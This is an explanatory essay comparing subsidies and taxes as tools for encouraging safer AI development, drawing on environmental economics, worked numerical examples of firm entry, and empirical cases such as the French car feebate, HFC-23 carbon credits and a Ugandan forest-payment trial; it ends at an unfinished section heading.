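# Paying AI Developers for Safe Behavior or Charging Them for Risky Behavior

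## The two instruments and why they look equivalent

A government that wants companies to develop artificial intelligence more carefully can pay them for safe conduct, through subsidies, tax credits, prizes or government contracts, or charge them for risky conduct, through taxes, fines or liability for damage. Economists have compared these two instruments for about a century, mostly with pollution in mind. Their oldest result is that paying and charging work equally well on any single decision. The two instruments differ in their effects on the number and size of developers and on public budgets, and in how likely a legislature is to pass them.

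### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The British economist Arthur Pigou developed the idea without using the term. In *The Economics of Welfare*, he observed that a factory's smoke imposes heavy costs on a town, through damaged buildings and extra laundry and lighting, that the owner doesn't pay. He also observed that scientific research benefits the public in ways nobody can charge for. Pigou proposed both instruments, writing that a government could correct for such effects with "bounties and taxes".

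AI development has many kinds of externalities, from higher electricity bills near data centers to lost jobs, but the ones that matter for safety are accidents and misuse. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give the example of models that make cyberattacks easier. The cost falls mainly on the victims and on institutions that must harden their systems, and developers do not fully count it when deciding whether to release a model. Faivre and Cen apply the same reasoning to catastrophic risks, such as losing control of an AI system, because the developer gains from pushing ahead while everyone shares the danger.

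To see why this leads to too little care, suppose a precaution costs a developer $3 million and lowers the expected harm from an accident (its probability times its size) by $10 million. The developer would have borne only $2 million of that harm, through lost customers and legal bills. Taking the precaution would leave society $7 million better off but the developer $1 million worse off, so the developer doesn't take it, even if it is neither reckless nor ill-willed.

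Developers do bear part of the harm, and markets sometimes punish carelessness effectively. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a formal model in which one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, and those firms lose money when the AI gives bad advice or produces toxic text. Competition generally pushed the firms to spend more on safety than would have maximized the industry's joint profit. The provider could still spend too little, because the fees it negotiated did not capture the full value of a safer model. But Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. Customers notice bad advice, but they have much less reason to leave a provider over a risk to strangers.

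The externality remains even in the largest catastrophes, where it matters most and where the developer's own staff and owners would be harmed too. People at the company have a reason to weigh the danger to themselves against what they stand to gain, but that calculation leaves out the danger to everyone else.

### Charges and payments

A charge is any instrument that makes a developer worse off for risky conduct, and a payment is any instrument that makes it better off for safe conduct. *The tragedy of the carrots* (Galle) calls them sticks and carrots and measures both from the status quo. The textbook charge is the Pigouvian tax, which taxes each unit of a harmful activity at the harm that one more unit does to others. *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) stresses that such a tax applies to the pollutant itself, not to the firm's output. For AI, that would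 mean taxing risk rather than revenue or the number of users.

Some charges on AI developers already exist. California's SB 53 regulates frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time. A large frontier developer that fails to report a safety incident, or departs from its own published safety framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The state's Attorney General brings the case, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Liability is also a charge, but an uncertain one, because the developer pays only after something has gone wrong and only if it can afford to. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that no court can collect for a catastrophe too big to insure, and proposes that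 developers pay extra when a smaller accident reveals that they were risking one.

On the payment side, *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for AI safety research and incentives for consumers who buy secure AI products. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* also recommends tax credits, along with procurement incentives, in which a government uses its own purchases to reward safer developers.

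Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. This is a charge if the baseline is a world in which the developer already has the tax benefit, but a withheld payment if the baseline is a world in which it never had one. The label depends on the baseline, which is a first hint of how close the two instruments are.

### One decision, worked through

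Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a developer $50 million, after subtracting its own expected losses from an accident, and causes $60 million of expected harm to others. Running the test removes that harm, but with no policy the developer skips it. The government could either charge the developer $60 million for skipping the test or pay it $60 million for running it. The figures below show the developer's gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with skipping the test under no policy.

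| | If it skips | If it tests | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| $60 million charge for skipping | −60 | −50 | +10 |
| $60 million payment for testing | 0 | +10 | +10 |

The last column shows the marginal incentive, which is what the developer gains or loses by taking one more step toward safety. It is $10 million under both instruments, so the developer tests under both. But the charge leaves the developer $50 million worse off than before, while the payment leaves it $10 million better off, a gap of $60 million.

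The particular figures don't matter. If the test costs *c* and the government sets the charge or payment at *t*, a developer facing the charge loses *c* if it tests and *t* if it doesn't, while a developer facing the payment gains *t* − *c* if it tests and nothing if it doesn't. Either way, it tests when *t* is larger than *c*. A developer that tests is always better off by *t* under the payment, because it ends up with *t* − *c* rather than −*c*.

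The reasoning rests on opportunity cost. Under the payment, a developer that skips the test gives up $60 million. The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic demonstration in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), where a rancher's third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbor's crops. If the law makes the rancher liable, he pays $3 in damages for keeping the steer. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that $3 by keeping it. The herd ends up the same size either way.

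The sum is set at $60 million, though anything above $50 million would have moved this developer, because a government rarely knows what a test costs each company. When the sum equals the harm, developers run the test if it costs less than the harm and skip it if it costs more, so the government doesn't need to know their costs. A developer whose test would cost $70 million skips it under either instrument, and should, because spending $70 million to prevent $60 million of harm wastes $10 million. If the sum were far below the harm, both developers would skip the test. If the first developer had promised the test in its safety framework, a single maximum penalty under SB 53 would take $1 million out of the $50 million it saved by skipping it.

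Society also gains a net $10 million either way, but the gain goes to different people. Under the charge, the public avoids $60 million of harm and the developer spends $50 million. The government collects nothing because the developer has chosen the safe behavior. Under the payment, the public avoids $60 million of harm but pays the developer $60 million, so it breaks even. The developer keeps $10 million after spending $50 million.

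Most safety work is a matter of degree, and the equivalence still holds there. In Fullerton's model, a factory can cut pollution unit by unit. A tax raises the cost of every unit it emits, and a subsidy for each unit cut below the earlier level raises that cost by the same amount, because emitting the unit forfeits the subsidy. Either way, pollution falls to the same level and consumers pay the same higher price. But the tax raises revenue and leaves competitive firms with no extra profit, while the subsidy uses public money and gives existing firms a profit that newcomers can't compete away, because only existing firms qualify. Tsoy finds a similar pattern for AI. Fines and subsidies both raise spending on safety, but fines cut participants' profits, while subsidies raise them and require public money.

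The two schemes are equivalent only if the developer expects the same sum under both. A payment for a finished test is certain, but damages depend on whether an accident happens, and the developer may judge that risk differently from the government. A developer that thinks an accident is half as likely as the government does expects to pay $30 million in damages, so it skips a $50 million test that it would have run for a $60 million payment. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that Pigouvian taxes fall short of the ideal outcome when beliefs about risk differ and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. They propose that the regulator first decide whether a system needs a trial before its release. A fixed fee for skipping the test prevents the developer's optimism from weakening the incentive, but the government may still set the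 wrong fee if it misjudges the harm.

### Who holds the right

The $60 million gap can also be read as the price of a right. Under the charge, the public has a right to safety and a developer must pay to skip the test, whereas under the payment, the developer has a right to take the risk and the public must pay the developer to give up that right.

Coase argued that economists had been too quick to assume who was harming whom. Protecting one party always harms the other, and the party that causes the damage may not be the one that can prevent it most cheaply. In another of his examples, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year, a device to stop it costs $90, and the neighbors could avoid the damage themselves for $40. A $100 tax would lead the factory to install the device, which costs $50 more than the neighbors' precautions. A $100 payment would have the same result. Similarly, software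 owners might be able to patch a flaw for less than it would cost an AI developer to stop its model from exploiting it. That is plausible for some harms, but it is hard to think of a cheap precaution the public could take against losing control of an AI system.

Coase showed that if bargaining were free, the outcome would not depend on who first held the right. The parties would trade until they settled on the cheaper precaution, and the law would only decide who ended up richer. Fullerton lists what such a bargain requires: clear rights, low negotiating costs, and a way to keep people from benefiting without paying their share. A doctor and a noisy neighbor might manage such a bargain, but a developer and several billion potential victims can't. A government therefore has to act for the victims, and its choice of instrument also determines, intentionally or not, who holds the right.

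Many people find it offensive to pay for safe behavior. EconPort's textbook entry *Subsidies for Abatement* gives the usual complaint that paying a firm to stop polluting violates the polluter-pays principle and concedes that the firm was entitled to pollute. Fullerton replies that such payments need not be unfair, because the polluters may be poor landholders along a river and the people who want clean water may be rich vacationers. That defense doesn't help frontier developers much. A better one would be that they are doing something lawful that many people want, and the public is asking for more care than the law has so far required. Whether this gives them a right to impose risk on strangers is a moral question that the arithmetic doesn't address.

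### What else the equivalence leaves out

The two instruments affect the government's budget differently. A charge raises nothing from a developer that runs the test, but it raises revenue from any risky conduct that continues. Some can continue even when the charge is set correctly, because a developer whose test would cost $70 million will skip it and pay the government $60 million instead. Galle notes that this revenue can replace other costly taxes. A payment costs the government the most when it succeeds, because every developer that runs the test is paid. Ten such developers would cost it $600 million, including any money that goes to developers that would have tested anyway.

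Paying also requires a baseline, the level of risk or safety spending from which the government measures improvement. The baseline is obvious for a single yes-or-no test, but for anything graded the government has to guess what the developer would have done unpaid, and the size of the payment depends on that guess. Coase's farmer would pay up to $6 to clear the neighboring land of cattle if he thought the rancher would otherwise keep three steers, and up to $9 if he thought four. In both cases the rancher gives up $3 by keeping the third steer, so a wrong guess doesn't change his incentive to give it up, but he has a reason to claim he will buy a fourth.

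Before deciding whether to test, a developer must decide whether to be in the business at all. A smaller developer might expect to earn $30 million from a new model if it skips the test. Under the charge, it would lose $20 million if it tested and $30 million if it didn't, so it doesn't build the model. Under the payment, it builds the model, tests it and makes $40 million. Whether the $60 million is a charge or a payment doesn't affect the decision to test, but it determines whether this developer is in business. A payment can therefore make each developer safer and still raise the industry's total harm, because more developers build models.

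## How a payment can cut each firm's harm and raise the total

An industry's total harm is the harm per firm multiplied by the number of firms. A payment for safe conduct reduces the harm per firm but increases the number of firms. The American economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates showed in the 1970s that the increase can outweigh the reduction, so that an industry does more harm with the payment than with no policy.

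Charging a polluter and paying it to pollute less leave the firm with different profits, as Bramhall and Mills pointed out. *The Instruments for Environmental Policy* (Oates and Baumol, 1975) concludes that, once firms have had time to enter and leave, payments lead to more firms, more output and a lower price than charges do. It calls it "plausible" that payments would also lead to higher emissions than if the government had done nothing. Some economists had treated the two instruments as interchangeable, including Kneese and Bower, whom the paper quotes as writing that for the allocation of resources "it would make no difference" whether a government charged a polluter or paid it.

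Baumol and Oates's textbook chapter *Taxes versus subsidies* (1988) examines whether payments could ever achieve the ideal outcome that taxes can. It contains a three-page proof of the entry result, which they credit to Eytan Sheshinski, but no numerical examples. Kohn's *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions* (1992) provides numerical examples and explains the mechanism plainly.

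### Why the price has to fall

Kohn begins with an industry in which every unit of output does the same harm, so a firm can reduce its harm only by producing less. The firms are identical and compete on price, and anyone may enter the industry. A very small firm has a high average cost because it spreads its fixed costs over few units, and a very large one does because it strains its capacity. Average cost reaches its minimum at some size in between. Competition holds the price at that minimum, since a higher price would attract new firms and a lower one would drive firms out.

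Now suppose the government pays every firm for each unit by which it cuts output below a baseline. A firm gives up some of that payment when it produces another unit, which raises its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) just as a tax would, so firms cut back. But the payment also lowers their average cost, so they make a profit. The profit attracts new firms, which qualify for the payment too, and their output pushes the price down until the profit is gone.

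Existing firms' cutbacks push the price up while entry pushes it down, but Mestelman (1981), in *Corrective Production Subsidies in an Increasing Cost Industry*, showed that the price must end up below its old level. If the price were above that level, a firm could turn down the payment, return to its old output and make a profit, because its costs without the payment haven't changed. More firms would therefore enter and push the price down. If the price were exactly at its old level, a firm would break even without the payment and do better by taking it, so new firms would still enter. Customers buy more at the lower price, and since every unit does the same harm, total harm rises.

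### The result in numbers

Suppose it costs a firm 100 + *q*² dollars to make *q* units. Its average cost is 100/*q* + *q*, which is lowest at 10 units, at $20. Making one more unit costs about 2*q* dollars. Customers buy *Q* = 180 − 4*P* units at a price of *P*, and each unit does one unit of harm. With no policy, the price is $20 and customers buy 100 units. Ten firms make 10 units each, and total harm is 100.

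A tax of $7.50 per unit raises average cost by $7.50 at every level of output. A firm's average cost is still lowest at 10 units, but firms now need a price of $27.50 to break even. At that price customers buy only 70 units, so seven firms remain. Harm falls to 70, and the government collects $525.

Suppose the government instead pays $7.50 for each unit below 10, on the same terms for old and new firms. A firm that makes *q* units receives 7.5 × (10 − *q*) = 75 − 7.5*q* dollars, so the payment combines a tax of $7.50 per unit with a flat grant of $75 for being in business. The tax gives the firm the same marginal incentive as before. The grant covers $75 of the firm's $100 fixed cost, and with only $25 left to recover, the firm can survive at a much smaller size.

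Two conditions determine where the industry settles. Each firm expands until the price equals the cost of one more unit, including the forfeited payment:

*P* = 2*q* + 7.5

Entry continues until revenue and payment together only just cover costs:

*Pq* + 75 − 7.5*q* = 100 + *q*²

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *q*² = 25, so each firm makes 5 units and the price is $17.50. Customers buy 110 units at that price, so there are 22 firms. Each does half as much harm as a firm did before, but total harm has risen by 10%. The government spends $825 on payments.

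Firms take time to enter and leave, and the two instruments look very different before that happens. The table compares the final outcomes with those while the number of firms is still fixed at 10.

| | Firms | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Total harm | Government budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 10 | 10 | $20.00 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tax, 10 firms | 10 | 8.3 | $24.17 | −$30.60 | 83.3 | +$625 |
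| Payment, 10 firms | 10 | 8.3 | $24.17 | +$44.40 | 83.3 | −$125 |
| Tax, after exit | 7 | 10 | $27.50 | 0 | 70 | +$525 |
| Payment, after entry | 22 | 5 | $17.50 | 0 | 110 | −$825 |

With 10 firms, the tax and the payment both cut harm by a sixth, to 83.3, so the equivalence that holds for a single decision also holds for the industry. Only profits differ, with a loss of $30.60 under the tax and a gain of $44.40 under the payment. The $75 gap is the grant. An official who measured harm at this stage would find the same reduction under either policy. The losses under the tax then drive out three firms, which lowers harm further, to 70, while the profits under the payment attract 12 more firms and push harm above its original level.

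The payment costs society more through inefficient production than through the rise in harm. If each unit of harm costs the public $7.50, the industry's net benefit to society (the value of its output to customers, minus production costs and harm) is $500 with no policy. The tax raises it to $612.50. The payment turns it into a loss of $137.50, which is $637.50 worse than doing nothing. Of that difference, $87.50 comes from the extra 10 units of output. The other $550 is waste, because 22 undersized firms make each unit for $25 when 11 firms of the cheapest size could make it for $20.

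A smaller payment would do less damage but would still not reduce total harm. Total harm settles at 100.4 with a payment of $2 per unit, 103.4 at $5 and 118.7 at $9. At $10, the grant would cover the entire fixed cost, and people could profit from setting up firms that produced almost nothing. Finkelshtain and Kislev (2004), in *Taxes and subsidies in a polluting and politically powerful industry*, derive the same pattern for any industry of this type. When the baseline is set at the cheapest size of firm, a payment makes firms smaller but increases their number and total output. They conclude that no optimal payment exists in the long run.

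In this example, the firms are identical, so total harm rises only because new firms enter. When firms differ, a payment can also delay exit. *Subsidies and Other Incentives*, part of the third assessment report by the UN climate panel (IPCC), notes that a payment can keep high-cost firms running that a tax would have closed. There can then be too many firms even before any new ones enter.

### Paying only the firms that already exist

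Limiting the payment to the 10 original firms would keep new firms from competing for it, and the government would know how much each original firm used to produce. This limit would not fix the problem, though, if other firms could still enter without the payment.

An unpaid newcomer can make 10 units at an average cost of $20, so the price cannot stay above $20 for long. At that price, each of the original firms cuts its output from 10 units to 6.25 and collects $28.13 for doing so. Together they make 62.5 units. Customers still want 100, so 3.75 newcomers supply the other 37.5. (Like Kohn's model, the example allows fractions of a firm.) Total harm is still 100, the same as before the payment.

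The government has spent $281 and shifted harm from the original firms to others without changing the total. Half of the money becomes profit for the original firms, about $14 each. The other half covers the extra cost of running them below their most efficient size. An auditor who visited those firms would find that each had cut its harm by 37.5%, but would miss the offsetting increase at firms outside the scheme.

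### When the total falls after all

Baumol and Oates warned that the payment could either raise or lower total emissions, and Mestelman found both outcomes in simulations. According to Kohn, Mestelman modeled an entire economy with two goods, in which pollution from making one good interferes with production of the other. Simulations like these show that both outcomes are possible, but not how common each one is in real industries.

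Total harm can fall if production becomes clean enough to offset the increase in output. In the example, output rises from 100 to 110 units, so harm per unit must drop by more than 9.1%. *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax* (Fullerton and Mohr, 2002) distinguishes a substitution effect, which reduces harm per unit of output, from an output effect, which changes the number of units. A tax reduces both harm per unit and output. A payment also reduces harm per unit, but it lowers the firm's costs, so it can increase output.

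Mestelman obtained lower emissions by letting the emission rate fall as each firm shrank. Kohn added equipment that removes pollution. In the example, suppose such a device costs $0.75 per unit of output and eliminates a fifth of the harm. No firm would buy it without a policy. If the government pays $7.50 for each unit of *harm* below 10, installing the device earns a firm $1.50 per unit of output in payments, so every firm installs it. The price falls to $16.75 and output rises to 113 units, but total harm falls to 90.4, so the payment is now better than no policy. A tax of $7.50 per unit of harm would lead firms to install the same device and would also shrink the industry, bringing total harm down to 58.4.

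The device also raises output a little further, from 110 units to 113, because it earns firms more than it costs them. Harm per unit must then fall by more than 11.5%, rather than 9.1%, for total harm to fall. So anyone judging a payment has to estimate how much cleaner production will become and how much the industry will grow, and the second estimate depends partly on the first. AI developers can often make a model safer without making fewer models, so the possible cut in harm per unit may be large.

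New firms may also face a shortage of an input that every firm needs. The simple version of the result assumes that an industry can expand without bidding up the price of its inputs. Mestelman made this assumption explicit and considered an industry where managers are scarce. Competition for managers raised firms' costs as new firms entered, which limited entry and could leave total emissions lower than before.

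Suppose that each firm in the example needs one skilled manager, whose salary is part of the $100 fixed cost. If there are only 10 such managers, firms bid up their salaries until the entire $44.40 of profit goes to the managers. The number of firms stays at 10, and total harm stays at 83.3. If higher pay attracts more managers, the outcome depends on how quickly pay rises. Sixteen firms making 6.25 units each would do the original 100 units of harm, and firms of that size could afford about $14 in extra salary. Total harm therefore falls if attracting six more managers would raise salaries by more than $14, and rises if it would raise them by less.

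The managers in this example gain most from the payment. In *The social choice of alternative corrective devices* (1984), Mestelman used another simulation to ask which policy the people in a model economy would vote for. A majority always preferred the tax to the payment, and a majority also preferred doing nothing to the payment. The tax's opponents were the people who controlled the scarce input that defines a firm, but even they supported it when the revenue was shared out extremely progressively. Mestelman cautioned that some of the majorities were fragile because many voters gained very little.

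Finally, a barrier such as a license, a patent or a very large startup cost may block entry altogether. An entry fee that canceled the $75 grant would also keep newcomers out. In either case, the industry in the example stays at 10 firms and 83.3 units of harm for as long as the payment lasts. That is less harm than 100 units, but more than the 70 under the tax, because the payment keeps all 10 firms in business when three of them should close.

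To match the tax, the government would have to keep paying firms after they closed. If a closed firm could collect $75, the full payment for making nothing, three of the 10 would close. The other seven would make 10 units each at a price of $27.50 and earn $75 each from their customers, so no firm would gain by switching. Harm would be 70. But this works only if new firms still can't enter the market. Otherwise they would replace the closed firms, and the government would be paying for closures that didn't reduce harm.

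These exceptions leave some room for payments, especially where taxes are unavailable. Mestelman suggested in *Production externalities and corrective subsidies* (1982) that a payment might be a second-best policy when a direct tax is not politically viable. Oates and Baumol similarly allowed that a payment may be better if the only feasible alternative is direct controls, because it allocates the cuts to the firms that can make them most cheaply and rewards firms for going beyond a fixed limit.

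### Whether a charge produces the right number of firms

Spulber (1985) proved in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality* that a tax on emissions shrinks the industry by the right amount if each firm is small and the tax equals the damage from one more unit of emissions at the ideal level of pollution. Firms then choose the right methods and size, and the right number of them stay in business.

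The proof depends on what a firm must cover to break even. An additional firm benefits society only if the value of its output exceeds its production costs plus the harm it does. A firm that pays for its harm is profitable only under the same condition. In the example, each of the seven firms left under the tax sells $275 worth of output, spends $200 making it and does $75 of harm, which leaves nothing over. If an eighth firm also made 10 units, the price would drop to $25. It would earn $250 against costs and taxes of $275, so it stays out, which is better for society. The 22 firms under the payment don't meet the condition. Each sells $87.50 worth of output, spends $125 making it and does $37.50 of harm, a loss to society of $75. Each firm survives because the grant covers exactly that loss.

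Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes*, argued that a tax per unit of output could not do all this by itself. Such a tax raises a firm's average cost by the same amount at every size, so the firm stays at the size that minimizes its private average cost. If larger firms do less harm per unit, for instance, larger firms would be better for the public, but the tax gives them no reason to grow. Carlton and Loury therefore proposed adding a lump-sum tax or subsidy for each firm. Spulber replied that the problem was taxing output. A tax on emissions already rewards a firm for choosing a cleaner size, so it doesn't need a lump-sum tax or subsidy alongside it.

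Spulber's condition that firms be small is harder to satisfy. A small entrant barely changes the damage from one more unit of pollution, so its tax bill roughly matches the harm it adds. A large entrant can raise the damage per unit considerably. Suppose the next unit of pollution does $6 of damage before a large firm enters, and this rises steadily to $10 as the firm adds 40 units. The firm adds $320 of harm, an average of $8 per unit. If the tax is set at the final $10 per unit, the firm pays $400. The extra $80 may keep out a firm whose benefits would have outweighed its harm. Spulber's remedy is to adjust the scheme so that a large firm pays for the damage it actually adds. This may well matter for frontier AI developers, which are few and large.

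Conrad and Wang (1993), in *The effect of emission taxes and abatement subsidies on market structure*, found that taxes and payments affect the structure of an industry in opposite ways, even when it has few firms. They compared perfect competition, oligopoly (a market with a handful of sellers) and a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals.

The number of firms can also change by more than output does. *A General Equilibrium Analysis of the Optimal Number of Firms* (Kohn, 1985) models an economy where a pollution tax changes the relative prices of labor and capital. The polluting industry's output fell by about 15%, but the number of firms fell by about a quarter, from 173 to 128, because the remaining firms grew larger. In the simpler example above, the tax leaves each firm's size unchanged, so output falls only because firms exit.

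Spulber found that ordinary regulation can have the same weakness as the payment. If a government lets every firm pollute up to a limit without paying, each new firm in effect receives a free property right, and too many firms enter. In the example, the ideal firm makes 10 units, so a government might cap each firm at 10. This would change nothing, because every firm already makes 10. To bring total harm down to 70, the government would have to cap each firm at about 4.3 units. About 16 firms would then make the same total that seven firms could make, but at $27.50 a unit instead of $20.

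## Payments that raised total harm in practice, and payments that worked

Payments for cleaner behavior have raised total harm in practice as well as in economists' models. A French car rebate led people to buy more cars, and a carbon credit scheme gave chemical plants a reason to make extra waste gas so they could earn money by destroying it. Other payments have reduced harm, including one that researchers tested in a randomized trial. These studies can show whether payments backfire, but they don't directly test Baumol and Oates's result about entry, because none of them counted firms entering an industry to collect a payment.

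### A rebate that sold more cars

In December 2007, the French government introduced the "bonus/malus" on new cars, a feebate, which charges those who do worse than a benchmark and pays those who do better. Buyers of cars that emitted up to 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer received between €200 and €1,000, and buyers of the few electric cars on sale received €5,000. Buyers of cars that emitted more than 160 grams paid between €200 and €2,600. Buyers of cars in between neither paid nor received anything.

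Buyers responded quickly, and cars emitting 101 to 120 grams rose from about 20% of sales at the end of 2007 to nearly 50% in early 2009. To find out whether total emissions fell too, D'Haultfoeuille, Givord and Boutin (2011), in *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation*, compared car registrations in September to November 2007 with those in March to May 2008. They left out the months in between, when many people hurried to buy high-emission cars before the fees began. They used a model of car choice to estimate what people would have bought without the scheme, and a travel survey to estimate how far they would have driven.

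The average new car emitted 3.9% less per kilometer because of the scheme, but sales rose by 13.2%. As a rough guide, each car would have had to do 11.7% less harm to offset the extra sales. The table breaks down the researchers' estimate, in thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per quarter. The long-run column assumes that cars last as long as they did before.

| Cause of the change | First months | Long run |
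|---|---|---|
| People choose cleaner cars | −80 | −895 |
| They drive more because fuel costs less per kilometer | +6 | +496 |
| The extra cars add driving | +10 | +1,691 |
| Factories build the extra cars | +232 | +232 |
| Total | +168 | +1,524 |

In the first months, car emissions rose by 1.2%, and all of the net increase came from manufacturing. In the long run, they would rise by 13.7%, mostly because more people would own cars. If the rebates also led owners to replace their cars sooner, the long-run increase would be 9.3%.

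The short-run estimate is more reliable than the long-run one. When D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues repeated the analysis for the previous year, as if the scheme had started then, they found no significant effect. The result also held when they assumed that cheaper driving doesn't lead people to drive more. The long-run estimate extrapolates from three months of sales to the life of a whole fleet, and some buyers in spring 2008 may have bought a car earlier than planned. It also leaves out any research the scheme prompted carmakers to do, although the researchers found that a 5% cut in every model's emissions would not have reversed their conclusion.

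The government had meant the fees to pay for the rebates. With the 2007 mix of car sales, the fees would have brought in about €255 per car sold and the rebates would have cost about €149. But so many buyers switched to small cars that the scheme lost €285 million in 2008. The rebates attracted many buyers, while the largest fees deterred people no more than the smaller ones did. The sharp steps between classes also weakened the scheme. The rebate was €200 for a car that emitted 121 grams and €700 for one that emitted 120 grams, so a buyer could gain €500 by choosing a car less than 1% cleaner. ICCT, a clean-transport research group, notes that manufacturers exploited these steps and that the losses averaged €300 million a year until the government adjusted the scheme.

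Smaller rebates might have avoided the problem. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues simulated a version that paid €200 instead of €700 for the most popular class and cut the other rebates similarly. Sales barely rose, and the long-run effect on emissions was indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the size of the original payments caused the harm.

The scheme may also have changed buyers' tastes. D'Haultfoeuille, Durrmeyer and Février found that French buyers came to prefer low-emission cars at about the time the feebate began, even after allowing for price. This shift explained 40% of the fall in new cars' average emissions over the period they studied. A lasting change in tastes would count in the scheme's favor, but it would have to be large to make up for the extra cars.

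### Waste gas made for the credits

Payments can also fail because firms inflate their own baseline. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Clean Development Mechanism, a Kyoto Protocol scheme, let plants in developing countries earn credits by destroying HFC-23 and sell them to industrialized countries. A plant could spend about 22 cents destroying the gas and earn $16 in credits, according to Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* At the time, 19 such projects accounted for half of the mechanism's credits.

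At those prices, a plant could profit by making waste gas just to destroy it. The extra gas did not reach the atmosphere, but each credit for destroying it allowed the buyer to emit a ton of carbon dioxide somewhere else, which added a ton to global emissions.

Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, tested whether plants had produced extra waste HFC-23 for the credits. The study compared periods when plants could claim credits with periods when they couldn't, and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't. A change in technology is an unlikely explanation, because the amount of waste changed with the crediting rules.

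The scheme's designers had foreseen some of this, and the rules included basic safeguards to keep the baseline realistic (Calel 2011, a comment on Schneider's article). Michael Wara nevertheless questioned the projects' additionality in 2007, meaning the share of paid-for work that would not have happened without the payment. The mechanism's board suspended the crediting method in 2010. Carbon Market Watch (2011), a campaign group, argued that the credits had led plants to make more HCFC-22 as well as more waste.

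Schneider proposed measuring every plant against a common benchmark. If a plant earned credits only for emitting less than a fixed amount of waste per ton of refrigerant, it would gain nothing by running its equipment wastefully. But it could still earn more credits by making more refrigerant, so a benchmark would also need a limit on how much output could earn credits.

The HFC-23 projects may not have raised global emissions overall, even though their credits were inflated. The crediting rules were conservative in some respects and gave no credit for some real cuts, and those cuts may have offset much of the inflation.

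The evidence of a manipulated baseline is more direct for plants in Russia, which earned credits through a related Kyoto scheme called Joint Implementation. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that waste gas at two chemical plants rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013, as Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports. The plants' output of their main products did not rise to match, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015), so higher demand for those products can't explain the extra waste.

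Kollmuss told reporters that the timing did not prove fraud, and Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre disputed the finding, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*. Weak oversight may have contributed. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that national governments regulated 97% of Joint Implementation projects themselves, and a government has little reason to scrutinize credits that its own companies are selling.

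### New farmland in place of old

The US Conservation Reserve Program pays farmers to stop growing crops on some of their land for ten to fifteen years, mainly to reduce soil erosion. When farmers retire land, crops become scarcer and prices rise, which gives other farmers a reason to plow new land. A farmer may also retire one field and start planting another. Economists call the combined effect slippage.

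Wu (2000), in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, estimated that for every 100 acres of cropland the program paid farmers to retire in the central United States, farmers brought 20 acres of other land into production. This canceled an estimated 9% of the program's reduction in water erosion and 14% of its reduction in wind erosion, so the program still achieved most of what the government paid for. Both figures are below 20%, which suggests that the new cropland eroded less easily than the land it replaced.

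Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation?*, reproduced Wu's numbers but doubted that the program had caused the new planting. Farmers choose whether to enroll, and the land they enroll tends to be poor. Farmers also start and stop planting poor land as prices change, so a region with a lot of it might show high enrollment and a lot of newly planted land even if neither caused the other. Roberts and Bucholtz also argued that Wu's data could not reveal slippage caused by higher prices. Higher crop prices affect farmers everywhere, so this slippage would be hard to see by comparing regions.

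Wu replied in 2005 that the program's rules and data were inconsistent with this account of enrollment, and that statistical tests had not detected the problem. But tests can miss a real problem, so this reply doesn't settle the matter.

Later studies used more detailed data. Uchida (2011), in *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program*, tracked individual farms through the agricultural census and found that the average farmer who enrolled part of a farm converted 25% of the farm's uncultivated land to crops as a result. *Slippage effects of land-based policies* (2017) used satellite images and also found evidence of slippage. Jacobson (2013) examined what happens after a contract ends and found that the program made some land 22% to 27% more likely to be farmed, although farmers were slightly more likely to use conservation practices on it. Some slippage seems likely, but its size is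 uncertain.

### Paying forest owners in Uganda

The disputes over farmland arise partly because farmers chose whether to take part. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem with a randomized trial in 121 villages in Uganda. In 60 of them, forest owners could receive 70,000 Ugandan shillings per hectare each year if they left their trees standing. The program ran for two years, and the researchers used satellite images to measure tree cover in every village.

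Tree cover fell by 4.2% in the villages with payments and by 9.1% in the others, so the program roughly halved the loss. The villages that received the offer were chosen at random, so the others show what would probably have happened without it. Jayachandran and colleagues also looked for signs that owners had moved their tree-cutting to nearby land and found none.

Most of the forest would have survived anyway. Of every 100 hectares of tree cover, about 91 remained after two years without the program and about 96 with it. If owners had enrolled all of that forest, the program would have paid for 96 hectares to save five, an additionality of about 5%. The program could still be worthwhile if its total cost was less than the harm from losing those five hectares. The working-paper version of the study compares the program's cost with the value of delaying the carbon emissions, and its summary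 describes the cost as relatively low. Owners could cut down the trees once the payments stopped, so the program may only have delayed the emissions.

### Comparing 1,500 climate policies

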